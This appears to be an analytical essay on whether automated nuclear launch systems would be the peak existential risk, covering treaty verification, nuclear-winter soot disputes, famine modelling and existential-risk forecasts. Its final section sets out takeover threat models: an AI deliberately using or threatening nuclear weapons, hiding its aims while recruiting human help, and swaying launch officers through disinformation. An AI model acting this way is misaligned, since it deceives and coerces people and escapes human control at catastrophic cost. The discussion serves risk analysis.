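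States are unlikely to show each other their source code. Even if they did, inspectors would still need to know that the launch computers were running that version, that nobody would update it after they left, and that no second system existed elsewhere. If a state published a digital fingerprint of its software, inspectors could detect changes to a copy they examined, but they couldn't rule out a hidden machine. If the software included a learned model, inspectors couldn't predict its behaviour just by reading its parameters.

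Limits built into hardware may be a little easier to verify. A state could build its network so that a launch order must pass through a switch that only a person standing beside it can close, and let inspectors examine the switch. The state could still remove the switch in a crisis, though that would take longer than changing a setting. It would also have to let foreigners into one of its most secret buildings, and Kimball notes that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals has expired.

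Cheating on a ban would bring limited rewards, however, because a state that wanted its automatic system to deter or coerce others would have to announce it, publicly breaking its pledge. A state might still build one secretly to reassure its own leaders that retaliation was certain. Errors in that system would endanger the other side, which would not know it existed, and a ban without verification would do little to prevent this.

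Schwartz and Horowitz want each country that signs their proposed ban to write it into domestic law. Domestic law has an advantage they don't mention. Russia will never get to read the American launch software, but Congress could require the Pentagon to show it to cleared inspectors who work for Congress. An engineer ordered to remove the human step could also point to a statute that forbids it. China, Russia and North Korea have no legislature independent enough to require such inspections.

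## Whether the resulting war would be existential

If a state broke its pledges and automated retaliation, whether that would be the peak of existential risk would depend on three probabilities multiplied together:

P(existential catastrophe) = L × F × E

L is the chance of a mistaken launch, F is the chance that it grows into a full exchange between major powers, and E is the chance that a full exchange causes extinction or permanent collapse.

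Automation on both sides could raise F as well as L, because nobody could hesitate before replying to a small accidental launch. Both sides might well automate, since Rendall and colleagues expect a race for advanced AI to encourage states to automate nuclear decisions.

Automation would have much less effect on the chance that a nuclear war would be existential, because a city burns the same way whether a person or a machine ordered the strike, and automation does not add warheads to an arsenal. The chance might still rise somewhat. Machines that launched before their silos were hit would get more warheads into the air, and a dead hand, which retaliates automatically after an attack, might aim at cities because the enemy's silos would already be empty.

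E therefore limits the total existential risk from one war. The earlier illustrative rates were one mistaken launch in 500 years with people in control and one in 50 years with machines. If half of the people's launches and 90 percent of the machines' grew into a full exchange, the chance of a full exchange within a century would be about 10 percent with people in control and 84 percent with machines. With E at 1 percent, switching from people to machines would raise the existential risk over the century from about 0.1 to 0.8 percent, and one war could not push it above 1 percent however unreliable the machines were.

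### From burning cities to famine

The nine nuclear states together have more than 12,000 warheads, but they would be unlikely to use them all. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study Congress requested, a country at war would more likely use about half its arsenal. The study's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.

Blast and fire alone would not come close to killing everybody. The greater danger is the fires' possible effect on the climate, which scientists named nuclear winter in the 1980s. Sunlight would heat the soot from burning cities and lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air within days or weeks. The soot could stay there for years, blocking sunlight, and crops would fail even in countries that had not been attacked.

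In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The table gives four of their six scenarios. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
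|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, farmland would cool by almost 15 °C at the worst point. The world as a whole was only about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age. Calories from the main crops would fall by around 90 percent three to four years after the war. Even the smallest war would cut them by 7 percent for several years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

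The last column depends on choices people would make after the war. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries stopped trading food, used up their stores in the first year, and fed people half the grain now fed to animals. They calculated how many people would starve if everyone else received just enough to live on. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none, and fed people all of the animals' grain, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. At 150 million tonnes, even these measures would not be enough.

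The model leaves out some adaptations that would save lives, such as switching to hardier crops or growing food that needs little light, like mushrooms. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination, and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which would make the famine worse.

### How much soot would rise

All these deaths depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would. The dispute is between university researchers, led by Alan Robock of Rutgers and Owen Toon of the University of Colorado, and scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Robock and Toon are both co-authors of Xia's, and Toon also helped write the original nuclear winter study in 1983.

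In 2018, Jon Reisner and others at Los Alamos simulated the 100-warhead war between India and Pakistan. In their model, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, compared with about 5 million in Robock and Toon's work, because the fires were too weak to lift most of the smoke that high. Robock and Toon replied that the simulated district resembled an American suburb, with much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. A later simulation at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Rain soon removed the soot when there was little fuel, but with enough fuel the soot rose and cooled the planet for years.

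Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months. This is some evidence for Robock and Toon's account of how soot climbs once it is high in the atmosphere. But those fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest scenario in the table, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

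Los Alamos found about one twenty-fifth as much soot in the stratosphere, a difference that matters a great deal for the risk of extinction. If the same ratio applied to the largest war, it would produce 6 million tonnes of soot instead of 150 million, close to the scenario in which 255 million people go without food. That would still be among the worst famines ever, but it would not threaten the species. The ratio might not hold, because larger warheads start larger fires.

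The 2025 study did not settle the argument. Its committee ran no models and did not estimate the outcome of any scenario. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the committee found broad agreement that large amounts of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but conflicting evidence on whether fires would lift that much. The committee listed basic unknowns, including what in modern cities would burn, how rubble burns, and how much soot rain would remove on the way up. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the committee also asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

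Both sides have interests that might influence their judgement. Ross observes that the laboratories doubting nuclear winter stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear posture and do not collaborate with the university researchers. The agency that runs those laboratories also paid for the 2025 study. But Ross was writing for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns on the other side, and some forecasters have noted that most research on nuclear winter comes from people who have campaigned for arms control. These interests do not settle which side is right about smoke. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

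### Who would be left

Even if Xia and her colleagues are right about the soot, their worst case leaves about 1.4 billion people with enough to eat, more than were alive in 1800. That figure assumes careful rationing, so the real number might be much lower. But humanity would go extinct only if that number fell to zero, or so low that the survivors died out.

Australia does best in the model, because its wheat would tolerate the cold, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Neither would necessarily stay secure, since hungry people from Asia and elsewhere would probably try to reach them. Other survivors might live on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic, which nobody has a reason to target.

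Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach them all. The warheads could not irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer considers engineered diseases a more plausible cause of extinction.

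This reasoning is strong for present arsenals but applies less to future ones. After a reader of the forum essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* raised the possibility of larger or different arsenals, its writer agreed to limit the claim to today's weapons. The superpowers had some 70,000 warheads during the Cold War, and they could build that many again.

The National Academies mention that changes in ice and snow could set off long-lasting ice age conditions, and that very few researchers have modelled such abrupt cooling. This uncertainty is a reason not to put the chance of extinction at zero, but it doesn't show what would kill the last communities in New Zealand.

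### Whether the survivors could rebuild

A war that left survivors would still be existential if they could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not mean restoring today's institutions or technology.

There are good reasons to expect some kind of recovery. Hundreds of millions of survivors would include engineers, farmers and doctors. Libraries would survive in unbombed cities, and ruined cities would be full of refined metal. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, starting with far less. Even if recovery took a thousand years, the war would not have been existential.

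Recovery could also fail. People have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first. If the powers had fired only half their weapons, survivors would still have thousands of warheads and perhaps the dispute that started the war. A comment on another forum essay, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because war could make other dangers worse or leave the world under a terrible regime that never ends.

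The indirect danger is the hardest both to dismiss and to estimate. Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide, so there is no record of how often it recovers. Survivors might build AI or biological weapons with fewer precautions, or take centuries to build them at all.

### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimate is from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Existential catastrophe here includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Chivers explains that Ord thinks a nuclear winter could conceivably kill everyone but is unlikely to, given what is known of physics and biology. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures show only "the right order of magnitude". In *The Precipice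 revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk of nuclear war had grown since the book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued in teams and then revised their forecasts. The institute compared the results with figures from Ord, the researcher Michael Aird, an informal survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

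| Estimate | What it measures | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2021 | Nuclear weapons' share of total existential risk by 2100 | 1.58% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction from nuclear wars before 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament's nuclear experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 because of nuclear weapons | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 | 0.1% |
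| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 because of nuclear weapons | 0.074% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or collapse without recovery by 2115 | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest. One of Ord's critics arrives at a much lower figure than any of these, about 6 in a trillion per year, by averaging two estimates that differ almost 9,000-fold. Because the figures vary so much, they are better for comparing risks than for measuring any one of them.

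The tournament is especially useful because it also asked about a nuclear catastrophe, which it defined as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years. The median forecast for 2100 was 4 percent among superforecasters and 8 percent among nuclear experts. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how deadly they thought such a war would be:

0.074 / 4 ≈ 2 percent for superforecasters, and 0.55 / 8 ≈ 7 percent for experts.

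These are the closest published equivalents to E, but they leave out permanent collapse, and a ratio of two medians is not any one person's forecast. Only 13 nuclear experts took part. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by more than seven for extinction, and the institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Resolving the dispute over soot would therefore probably help answer this question more than another estimate of false alarms.

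### Whether "peak" is the right word

Ord ranks AI that does not share human aims as the greatest existential risk, at 1 in 10 over the century, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. The tournament's forecasters also rated AI a greater risk than nuclear war. Their median estimates for extinction from all causes were 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction from AI, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent, about five times each group's figure for nuclear war.

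These forecasts mostly concern a world in which people control the missiles, so a defender of "peak" can fairly say that automation would change them. But for nuclear extinction to become as likely as extinction from AI, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would have to rise from the superforecasters' 4 percent to about 21 percent, or from the experts' 8 percent to about 44 percent, if such a catastrophe stayed as deadly as the forecasters thought.

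Suppose, for illustration, that automated retaliation systems launched by mistake once every 50 years and that each launch had a 90 percent chance of escalating to a full exchange. The chance of a full exchange by 2100 would then be about 74 percent. If two rival powers ran systems that unreliable for decades, automated retaliation might be the greatest threat to human survival, or at least equal to the greatest.

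The claim is much harder to defend as a description of today's risk, because no state is known to have such a system. If there were a 1 in 20 chance that two rivals would build one soon, the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would rise by about 4 percentage points. Superforecasters' estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction would rise to roughly 0.15 percent and experts' to roughly 0.8 percent, both still well below their estimates for extinction from AI.

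### An AI with its own use for the missiles

All of this assumes that the machine makes a mistake. An AI whose goal was to control the world, or whose goal humans stood in the way of, might use nuclear weapons deliberately. It could then keep hunting the survivors after the missiles ran out, which is when a mistaken war would end.

Vermeer's team concluded that, to cause human extinction, such an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the weapons or other physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. A false alarm could start a war without any of these conditions, but it would not give anyone the means to kill the survivors.

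The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, thinks this is the wrong test. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took power through a few nuclear strikes, or only the threat of them, could decide later what to do with humanity. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future would be existential even if everybody lived comfortably.

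This is a good objection to a test that counts only extinction. It does not show that an AI could hold on to power, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country. An AI would also have reason to avoid a full exchange, because it would need power stations, data centres and chip factories, many of which are in or near cities. It would probably gain more from threatening to launch than from launching.

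Launch authority would make such an AI's threats believable from the first day. But the danger would come mainly from the AI's aims and abilities, and would remain even if the AI were kept away from the missiles. According to the Observatory, RAND's full report also considers it a serious risk that AI could use disinformation to influence the people authorised to launch.
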